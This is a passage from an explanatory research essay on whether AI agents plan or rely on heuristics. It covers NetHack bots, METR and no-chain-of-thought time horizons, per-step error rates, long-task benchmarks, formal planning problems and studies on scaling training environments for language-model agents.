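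These parts of the bot plan, but mostly only one action ahead. The long-range strategy is a set of written behaviours with conditions for when each should take over. The bot stops exploring to fight when a monster appears, and stops fighting to heal in an emergency. It eats safe, fresh corpses until full, eats stored rations when hungry, and prays as a last resort when fainting. AutoAscend's developers say these food rules improved results significantly, especially for weak fighters, although the rules don't compare possible futures.

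The bot therefore plans where it has a good model and uses rules where it doesn't. For example, it can calculate where a ray will bounce but can't predict what is on the next level. People worked out much of the strategy beforehand, by playing the game since 1987 and publishing what they learned. The searchless chess networks also relied on work others had done in advance, although NetHack players learned a lot from their characters' deaths as well as from planning.

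### What an accurate model changes

In general game playing, the description of the game is an exact model. The program always has the current position, and it can work out the result of any sequence of moves without playing them. Only the other players' choices are uncertain, and the description lists all their legal moves.

A NetHack agent has to guess what is behind each door, which monsters will appear and whether a blow will land. The official test rules also forbid saving the game, trying something and reloading, so an agent can't use the game itself as a simulator. Forecasting errors build up quickly. If a forecast has a 95% chance of being right at each step, it has a 36% chance of being right for 20 steps in a row and a 0.6% chance for 100. A planner can tolerate some wrong details, but its forecasts become less reliable the further ahead it looks.

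Search would also have had very little time in the NetHack Challenge. In the development phase, each entry had two hours to play 512 games, or about 14 seconds per game, whereas CadiaPlayer had ten seconds per move in Björnsson and Finnsson's tests. With 113 possible keys at every step, looking three steps ahead in NetHack means considering about 1.4 million sequences, although many would be pointless.

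Any of several differences between the two competitions would help to explain why search won in general game playing and rules won in NetHack, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. In general game playing, programs receive an exact model of the game and time to use it, but developers don't see the game until the last moment. NetHack is hard to predict, but developers can study its source code and a large collection of published advice.

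Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence that having a model of the game matters, because their agents can choose how to play. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, one Claude Fable 5 agent wrote its own chess engine, which looks ahead to pick moves, and kept improving it between games. In NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 added a useful rule to pray only through a program it had written, after a character died while Opus was praying with raw keystrokes. These are single examples from different AI models, but they fit the explanation because Fable wrote a search program for chess, which it could simulate, while Opus wrote a rule for NetHack, which it couldn't.

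Fox and colleagues also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. In one game, the agent moves two blocks through a maze. With a complete log of its moves, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted the result of each move, then used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five attempts, compared with an average of 34.2% without the complete log.

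An agent therefore doesn't need to be given an accurate model if it can build one from experience. Building one was feasible in a small maze where the whole board was visible, but it is much harder in NetHack, where the agent may die before it has seen enough to learn what its actions do.

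## Language models on long tasks: deliberation, reliability and length

GPT-5.5 found its route through the block maze by writing and running a program, which took a good deal of reasoning before the blocks moved. Language models can also answer a question immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If long tasks reward planning, models that deliberate should do much better on them than models that answer immediately. They do, but deliberation helps with more than planning, and a model can fail a long task for reasons other than a lack of foresight.

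### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages their successful times. It also runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

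METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised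 horizons by 28% to 47%.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and they don't necessarily look 27 hours ahead. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This takes memory and persistence but not necessarily much look-ahead, since an agent might manage it by fixing each problem as it appears.

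### Three minutes without written reasoning

Before answering, a language model usually writes out its reasoning in a *chain of thought* (CoT), which it can build on as it goes. In their study *Think Fast*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured what models can do without one, and they summarise the results in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

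The researchers estimated each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had real data for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second was the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve the question in eight attempts.

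GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Time horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

In September 2026 the same group tested a newer model in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and the suite has few questions long enough to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the short-answer questions gave an estimated horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit on the estimate. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong.

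Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the assumption about the imaginary questions, the researchers pointed out that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, such as sudoku. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The change in raw scores is easier to interpret.

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
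|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs | 37% | 70% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual patterns | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Psychologists use the Tower of London to test planning, and the strength of a chess move depends on the moves that follow it. Astra's gains on both tasks could come from better pattern recognition or from looking ahead inside the network, as Leela's chess network does.

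One experiment shows that Astra can do useful extra work without writing it down. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but the model's score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. The Sokoban agents also solved more levels when they had to wait before moving, but waiting gave them more steps of calculation in sequence. A transformer has the same number of layers however much it reads, so the extra numbers only let it calculate more in parallel. The numbers didn't help on every benchmark, and they lowered the score on one.

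A model may therefore do some internal search even when it answers immediately. Written reasoning also doesn't always involve search. For example, a model that adds up a column of figures in writing is deliberating, but it isn't comparing courses of action.

### Why the two horizons can't be subtracted

The gap between GPT-5.5's three minutes and METR's 27 hours doesn't show how much deliberation helps. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and to solve one an agent has to read files, edit code and run it, which a model limited to a one-word reply can't do. Most questions in *Think Fast* are short exam questions and puzzles. The two projects also estimated human times differently and tested different models, and METR's agents get tools, feedback and far more computation as well as the chance to reason.

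*Think Fast* offers a better comparison because it includes one model that reasoned about the same questions. Ward and colleagues dropped every question that o3-mini couldn't solve in eight attempts. They report that models answering immediately rarely solved any of the dropped questions. With reasoning and several attempts, o3-mini could therefore solve nearly every question in the suite that much newer models could solve immediately.

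The growth rates differ as well. Ward and colleagues found a doubling time of 373 days, about twice the 182 days they give for METR's original study. The two trends separate after GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to most gains since then coming from written reasoning. Comparing rates is somewhat safer than comparing horizons, because overstating every human time by the same factor wouldn't change a project's doubling time. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, its horizon grows about tenfold in a year, while one that doubles every 373 days almost doubles.

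Deliberation clearly earns more reward on long tasks, but these comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from planning.

### Fewer mistakes per step

An agent also has more chances to make a mistake on a long task. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the agent has even odds of finishing a task of

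n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

In this calculation, if one step corresponds to one minute of human work, a one-hour horizon requires an error rate of 1.15% per step and a 27-hour horizon requires 0.043%. A 27-fold drop in the error rate would therefore account for the whole rise in METR's horizons since March 2025, even if models looked no further ahead than before.

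Correcting mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 690. Mistakes are easier to correct in software, where the agent can run tests and undo a bad change, than in Sokoban, where a bad push is permanent.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) isolated this kind of reliability by giving models the whole plan and having them keep a running total. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context already contained their earlier mistakes. Increasing model size did not remove this effect of earlier mistakes, but letting models reason before each answer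 did.

The benefit of reasoning there came entirely from better execution. The falling accuracy also means the formula can be too optimistic. If an agent starts with an error rate of 0.1% per step and the rate doubles after every 100 steps, it has a 50% chance of having made an error after about 300 steps instead of 693.

### Tasks that always fail

The simple formula also predicts how success should vary among tasks of similar length, but it predicts this badly. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If its mistakes were independent, it would succeed between 40% and 63% of the time on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. In six attempts at each task, it would succeed every time on at most 7% of the tasks and fail every time on at most 5%.

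According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Something other than length must separate the two groups. The model may lack the knowledge for some tasks, or need to foresee something it can't, or face many more risky steps in one three-hour task than in another. The pattern doesn't show which of these is responsible, but it rules out a constant error rate as the whole explanation.

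Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into *bias*, the error in its average behaviour, and *variance*, the error from differences between runs. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

For example, suppose a piece of code has to pass one test. If every attempt fails, all the error is bias and the incoherence is 0. If half the attempts pass, the total error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so the incoherence is 0.5. In this case incoherence equals the pass rate, so comparing incoherence between groups is most informative when their scores are similar.

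Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer runs, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but substantially more incoherent.

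This fits the idea that random slips accumulate, but the cause could run the other way, with a model writing more because it has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, so length alone probably doesn't cause it. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models.

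In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The larger networks had learned roughly where to go, but their paths still varied from run to run.

High variance doesn't prove that an agent isn't planning, since a planner that picks among several rough plans would also get different results from run to run. The models in the study are from 2025 and well behind current models.

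### One long run or many short ones

If success on long tasks were mostly a matter of luck, an agent could do as well by restarting repeatedly as by continuing a single run. With a 10% chance of success per hour, at least one of twelve separate one-hour attempts would succeed 72% of the time. A single twelve-hour run would have the same chance of success if the agent learned nothing from its earlier failures.

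ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) compares continuous runs with independent restarts. It contains 134 tasks, including scientific problems, large software projects and machine-checked proofs, on which agents work for at least 12 hours. Recorded human effort averages 57 hours per task. Agents can run their own tests at any time and can submit their work to a separate judge that scores it on hidden cases. Continuous runs did better than restarts, so the agents were carrying something useful forward. Agents with larger context windows also retained more of their progress.

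Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how sharply the score rises. If S_max is 60 points, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the agent would have 30 points after two hours, 40 after four and about 51 after twelve.

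ByteDance Seed explains this curve by treating a task as a network of parts, each worth some points. Completing one part makes its neighbours easier to complete. Parts become complete at random, at a rate that depends on how much the finished parts help. The explanation doesn't involve planning, so an agent with no foresight could produce the same curve. Other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as well, so the fit doesn't confirm the explanation.

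Earlier experience can also mislead an agent. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Experience from earlier in a task usually improved the next solution, but it sometimes preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent close to a mediocre solution. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

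In these tasks, the strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged three runs, but by only 0.122 when they took the best of the three. Weaker models could often reach a good solution but did so less reliably.

However, the agents seemed to have more trouble deciding what to try than carrying it out. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for turning their ideas into working, correct results, but only 0.47 to 0.61 for how quickly their chosen directions led to a strong solution. The two scales measure different things, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

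### Formal planning problems

Formal planning problems remove much of this uncertainty. As in general game playing, the solver receives an exact description of the task. It must produce a complete list of actions that reaches the goal, and a program checks the list. Early language models were bad at producing such lists.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with conventional planning programs on 360 new problems of eight types. The language models could reason in text but not use tools, and the planning programs had up to 30 minutes per problem. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

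The researchers also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-5 then solved 152 problems and Gemini solved 231.

| Problem type (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
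| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |

The models did best on Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement, a stored rule that works for any number of blocks without comparing alternatives. In Sokoban, the conventional planner did better than the models.

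Miconic is an exception to the apparent division between long plans that follow a rule and plans that need foresight. The task is to carry elevator passengers to their floors, and collecting and delivering them one at a time always works, but Gemini still missed nine of the 45 problems. Its failures probably have more to do with writing out a very long plan without a mistake than with finding a plan that works. GPT-5's longest valid plan, at 1,729 steps, was also for a Miconic problem.

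Gemini's reasoning text mixes tricks for particular problem types with general problem-solving methods. It also shows that the model recognised four of the eight types even with scrambled names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. On the four types it didn't recognise, it lost only seven problems in total, which is good evidence that it wasn't merely recalling solutions.

These scores don't measure a reward gap, because the language models used far more computing power than the conventional planners. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests the same models with and without a formal planning pipeline on PlanBench, an older and much easier set of problems. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77% to 92% but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which scored about 97% without it. On problems this easy, a separate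 planner adds little to a good enough model. However, GPT-5.4 did much worse without the pipeline, so this isn't true of all newer models.

### Judgment without quick feedback

A planning problem has a goal that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update also included tasks with no such check. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

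Newer models do better even on these tasks. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas those of models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result quickly, which is one reason models have improved most at maths and coding. Weak judgment would limit both planners and heuristics. MuZero's search failed in unfamiliar mazes partly because it couldn't distinguish good positions from bad ones there. Similarly, a model that can't recognise a useful test won't find one by comparing more designs.

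### Shorter horizons in real use

Data from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than METR's 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how often coding agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates had generally risen since January, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

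OpenAI updated the figures in a second *Research acceleration* report in November. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

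In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such figures discredit forecasts built on METR's trend. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend using general capability scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, and Naam finds the gap is growing.

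Some of the difference arises because METR bases its human times on skilled people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, so a job that takes a specialist 16 minutes could count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. METR also gives its agents complete instructions and a clear test of success. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Neither set of figures is wrong, but METR's apply better to well-defined tasks than to a researcher's ordinary requests.

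OpenAI's figures provide another check on the idea that long tasks fail because independent mistakes accumulate. If three hours is typical of the two-to-four-hour group, its 46% success rate implies 21% at six hours and 80% at about 52 minutes. The actual rate for four to eight hours was 35%, and Naam estimates that the 80% point is at 16 minutes. Success therefore falls faster than the formula predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Many short requests must fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as unclear instructions or missing background knowledge.

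Work inside the companies also tests long-range planning less than the hours suggest. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. People still decide which research to pursue and whether to continue it, so the agents mostly receive tasks after the choices with the longest-term consequences have been made.

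## Adding training environments for language-model agents

Besides giving agents longer tasks, developers can broaden training by adding environments. Small transformers switched from recalling their training tasks to solving new ones once they had trained on enough different tasks. Several research groups have looked for a similar effect in language models. They mostly find that extra environments help on unfamiliar tasks, and several find that each addition helps less as the number of environments grows.

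### One method for every environment, or one for each

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used coding agents to generate 36 small text environments with different rules, then compared ways of learning them. Most of these methods leave the agent's weights fixed. Instead, a second model reads records of the agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's instructions or program. Some methods are designed to infer the environment's rules, and others to correct particular mistakes.

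No method was best in every environment. With Qwen-2.5-7B, rewriting the program to fit the environment's rules raised the score from 34% to 62% in one environment but lowered it from 35% to 32% in another. In the second environment, rewriting the program to correct mistakes raised the score to 49%.

The researchers therefore compared the best single method with an ideal chooser that uses the best method for each environment.

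| Environments | Model | Methods tried | No learning | Best single method | Best method for each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 5 | 17.53% | 25.09% | 28.86% | 3.77 |
| 6 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 34.99% | 42.99% | 46.34% | 3.35 |
| 36 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4 | 39.41% | 42.40% | 47.75% | 5.35 |

The best single method gained about 8 points over no learning on six environments but only 3 on all 36, and it fell further behind the ideal chooser. The two comparisons also used different models and different numbers of methods. If we count only the four methods used on all 36 environments, DeepSeek's difference on six environments is 2.79 points.

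This comparison comes close to measuring the reward gap because it tests a fixed approach against one that adapts to the situation, at two levels of breadth. But both approaches are strategies for learning, and neither is clearly the planner. The ideal adaptive chooser could be a table with one entry for each of the 36 environments. The best fixed method was to work out each environment's rules and write them into the agent's instructions, which resembles giving the agent a world model.

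The chooser also picks its methods after seeing their scores, so it benefits from luck. Suppose four methods are equally good on average, but their scores in each environment vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. For N environments, the expected difference is about

1.03 × 5 × (1 − 1/√N),

which is zero for one environment, 3.0 points for six and 4.3 for 36, and never exceeds 5.2. The formula is the same whether the variation is real or pure noise. Some widening would therefore appear even if no method truly suited one environment better than another. Choosing each method on one set of levels and scoring it on another would remove the luck.

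### More environments or more data?

Adding environments usually adds training data too, so either could cause an improvement. To separate the two effects, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments for *RLVE* that each generate unlimited problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. When a model gets at least 90% of an environment's hardest current problems right, the environment adds harder ones.

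Four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, were trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with the rest of the training kept the same. On 2,500 problems from 50 other environments, scores rose consistently with the number of training environments. A shortage of problems can't explain this, because even a single environment can supply unlimited problems. The comparison covers only unfamiliar environments, and it jumps from 16 to 256 training environments, so it provides little evidence about when gains level off.

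Zeng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments after its original training had almost stopped improving it. Its average score on six maths, coding and logic benchmarks rose by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training for more than three times as long. This is weaker evidence about breadth, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty.

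*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments. With a fixed training budget, two Qwen3 models improved gradually as the number of environments rose from 8 to 2,739. A model that trains on more environments gets less practice in each, so there is a trade-off between breadth and difficulty. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 54.25% on five benchmarks, against 53.52% when trained with RLVE. SCALER used nearly seven times as many environments as RLVE for this gain of less than a point, although the training methods also differed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.4 points.

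Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 synthetic coding problems, either all from one environment or 5,000 from each of four. In the single environment, the model writes a program that fits a description and examples. In the other three, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a test fail.

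Training on all four significantly improved results on maths benchmarks, which were unlike anything in the training. On coding benchmarks, the model was slightly less likely to solve a problem in one attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. By contrast, performance levelled off early even when the researchers increased the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000.

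In one of the added environments, the agent predicts what a program will do. This is a small exercise in world modelling, so it may have taught the agent something useful for planning. But the study compares only training on one environment with training on four, so it can't show whether the gain came from variety in general or from the particular environments added.

### Worlds, tasks and repeated attempts

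*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate breadth from quantity. He, Chen and colleagues varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, one at a time. The runs that varied environments or tasks all used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 training updates.

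They defined the loss L as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the quantity they increased and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. A larger α means faster improvement. The last column below uses their results for Qwen3-8B on maths and code to calculate how much D must grow to halve the part of the loss that can be removed.

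| What increases | α | Growth needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | about 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | about 14 times |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | about 545 times |

The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, training algorithm and subject. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect.

α depended heavily on what was new about an environment. It was 0.44 for a new world, such as an unfamiliar code repository or app, 0.28 for new tools or rules within the same world, and only 0.07 for new content, such as another problem in the same repository. Counting every randomly generated level as a separate environment would therefore greatly overstate breadth, as would counting a thousand mazes that can all be solved by one rule.

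### More tasks and longer ones

In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to work for hours on software projects. They trained it first on 40,820 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K3, and then with reinforcement learning. As the number of reinforcement-learning tasks increased from 1,000 to 8,000, scores on the FrontierSWE and Terminal Bench 2.0 benchmarks rose consistently, and the researchers report no levelling off.

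The finished model scored 26.4% and 57.2% on these benchmarks, compared with 10.2% and 27.3% before any of this training. These gains include what it learned by copying Kimi K3, so they don't show how much the extra tasks added. The researchers don't say whether they held computing time fixed. If each run went through its tasks the same number of times, the largest run had eight times as much practice as the smallest. The researchers also didn't compare the runs on familiar tasks.

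The experiment increases the number of tasks more clearly than their variety, since every task asks for changes to existing software. In the largest set, 3,000 of the 8,000 tasks were chains of five randomly chosen projects. In a separate test, adding such chains to a simpler version of the training raised the FrontierSWE score from 22.7% to 24.9%.

Chaining makes a task about five times as long, but it doesn't require the agent to look further ahead because the five projects are unrelated. It does reward reliability, since the agent gets the main reward only if every project passes its tests. The improvement from chaining could therefore easily come from reliability rather than planning.

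### The same tasks with different software

An agent's *harness* is the software that connects the model to its task. It supplies instructions and tools, and determines how the model sees results and what it remembers. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five harness components, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained models with either one combination or a balanced set of 18, in both cases for 300 steps on the same collection of tasks.

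The table shows scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks that were not used in training. The last column uses Claude Code, the software of a commercial coding agent, which neither version had trained with.

| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.82% | 48.12% | 46.02% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63% | 58.60% | 49.62% |

Variety raised the score on unseen combinations by 10.48 points and lowered it on the original harness by 0.19. A developer using only the original harness would see no advantage in the more general agent, and training on that harness alone would give it no extra reward. If training included many harnesses, however, an agent that had specialised in one would lose reward on the others. The ten-point difference gives a rough idea of how much, assuming those harnesses were about as unfamiliar to it as the 18 in the test.

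That would be a reward gap in favour of flexibility, which need not involve planning. The largest improvements were in keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors. Simple rules, such as "read the tool's description before using it", could produce all three improvements.

More variety did not always help. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, training on 18 harnesses gave better results than training on 1, 3 or all 243 at the same budget, even though the full set included the combinations used in the test. The full set may have done worse because the model had too little practice with each harness. At 16 tasks per step, each harness appeared with about 267 tasks during training in the set of 18, but with about 20 in the set of 243. The choice of harnesses also mattered, since 18 random combinations did worse than the balanced 18.

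### Where the gains level off

Other studies find diminishing returns at very different points. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four kinds of tool-using task rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains per environment after 500. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made the model much worse, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement from 240 to 969 synthetic apps.

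*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a smaller gain from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75, but the second step also adds only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. Under He and colleagues' formula, returns diminish from the start. Going from 100 to 1,000 environments removes the same proportion of the remaining avoidable loss as going from 10 to 100, but requires ten times as many new environments.

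Environments can also interfere with one another. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained image-based agents on up to 200 environments with a fixed computing budget, and performance sometimes fell as they added more. In a smaller experiment, one model trained on all the environments averaged 43.2%, while separate models for each environment averaged 48.4%. When the same tasks were given as text, the shared model scored 69.5% and the separate models 70.4%. Most of the interference therefore seems to come from learning to read the images, not from conflicts between the tasks.

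A fixed set of environments may also stop teaching the model anything new. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write new environments as it trained and rewarded it for problems it solved much better with a hint than without one. At 30 billion parameters, this method beat the strongest baseline with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks.

### Planning or a larger stock of skills?

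None of these studies measures planning directly. A model could do better in a new environment because it compares possible plans or because it has learned more routines that happen to work there. In their June survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that many language-model agents remain largely reactive, choosing actions without an explicit model of how their environment will change.

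Benchmarks may also resemble the training tasks. *EnvScaler* (2026) compared descriptions of its training and test environments and found that the gains did not depend mainly on how similar they were. However, two environments can have different topics and tools yet reward the same routine.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) used a stricter test. It trained agents to answer questions about one fictional world, then tested them in other fictional worlds that shared no facts with it. The agents did as well in the new worlds as in the original, and the Qwen2.5 agents searched more often when a question required more linked facts. The agents had learned a general skill, but that skill could be the rule "look up the next link until you find the answer", which works for any number of links without comparing plans.

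Practice at planning may carry over to other kinds of task. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that models trained on Sokoban did well in quite different settings, including a simulated science laboratory. Training environments that required more planning tended to give better transfer, but the study included only a few environments, and the researchers call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

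A better experiment would train one copy of a model on a few environments and another on many, with equal computing time and equal numbers of problems. It would then test both copies in new environments, each with a version where the agent can undo its mistakes and a version where it can't. The two versions would have the same tools and number of steps, but the irreversible one would require more foresight. If training on many environments produces a better planner, that copy's advantage should be larger in the irreversible version. If it only adds routines, the advantage should be similar in both versions, unless one of the routines is a cautious rule for irreversible actions.

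Changing the goal or the rules would help rule that out. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tried something similar in AutoEnv by reversing the meanings of words without changing the rules, so that something called poison might restore health. Scores fell by 68.8%, which suggests that the models relied heavily on what the words normally mean. A good planner might also start badly, but it should change its whole plan once it discovered what poison did, whereas an agent with a stock of routines would have to correct them one at a time.

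To measure the reward gap itself, researchers could also train a second model of the same size to output the first agent's actions immediately, without deliberating, and give it the same total budget for training and running. If the second model did equally well in new environments, heuristics would be enough for those tasks, even if the first agent had planned.

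## How broad and how long frontier training has become

If broad and long training favours planners, the effect on the leading language models depends on how broad and long their training is. Developers' reports from the past year show growth in both, but they rarely count the same things. Estimating a growth rate therefore means combining counts of environments and tasks, lengths of attempts, computing budgets and prices.

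### Three reports from DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers the clearest comparison because it published reports on three successive models within ten months. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 85,267 training tasks for agents. About 50,000 involve searching the web, 25,000 repairing software and 6,000 writing code to answer questions in maths, logic and data science. The other 4,417 are general tasks set in 1,827 environments that an AI agent generated. DeepSeek also built a working environment for each software problem, so the number of environments is either 1,827 or tens of thousands, depending on whether those are counted.

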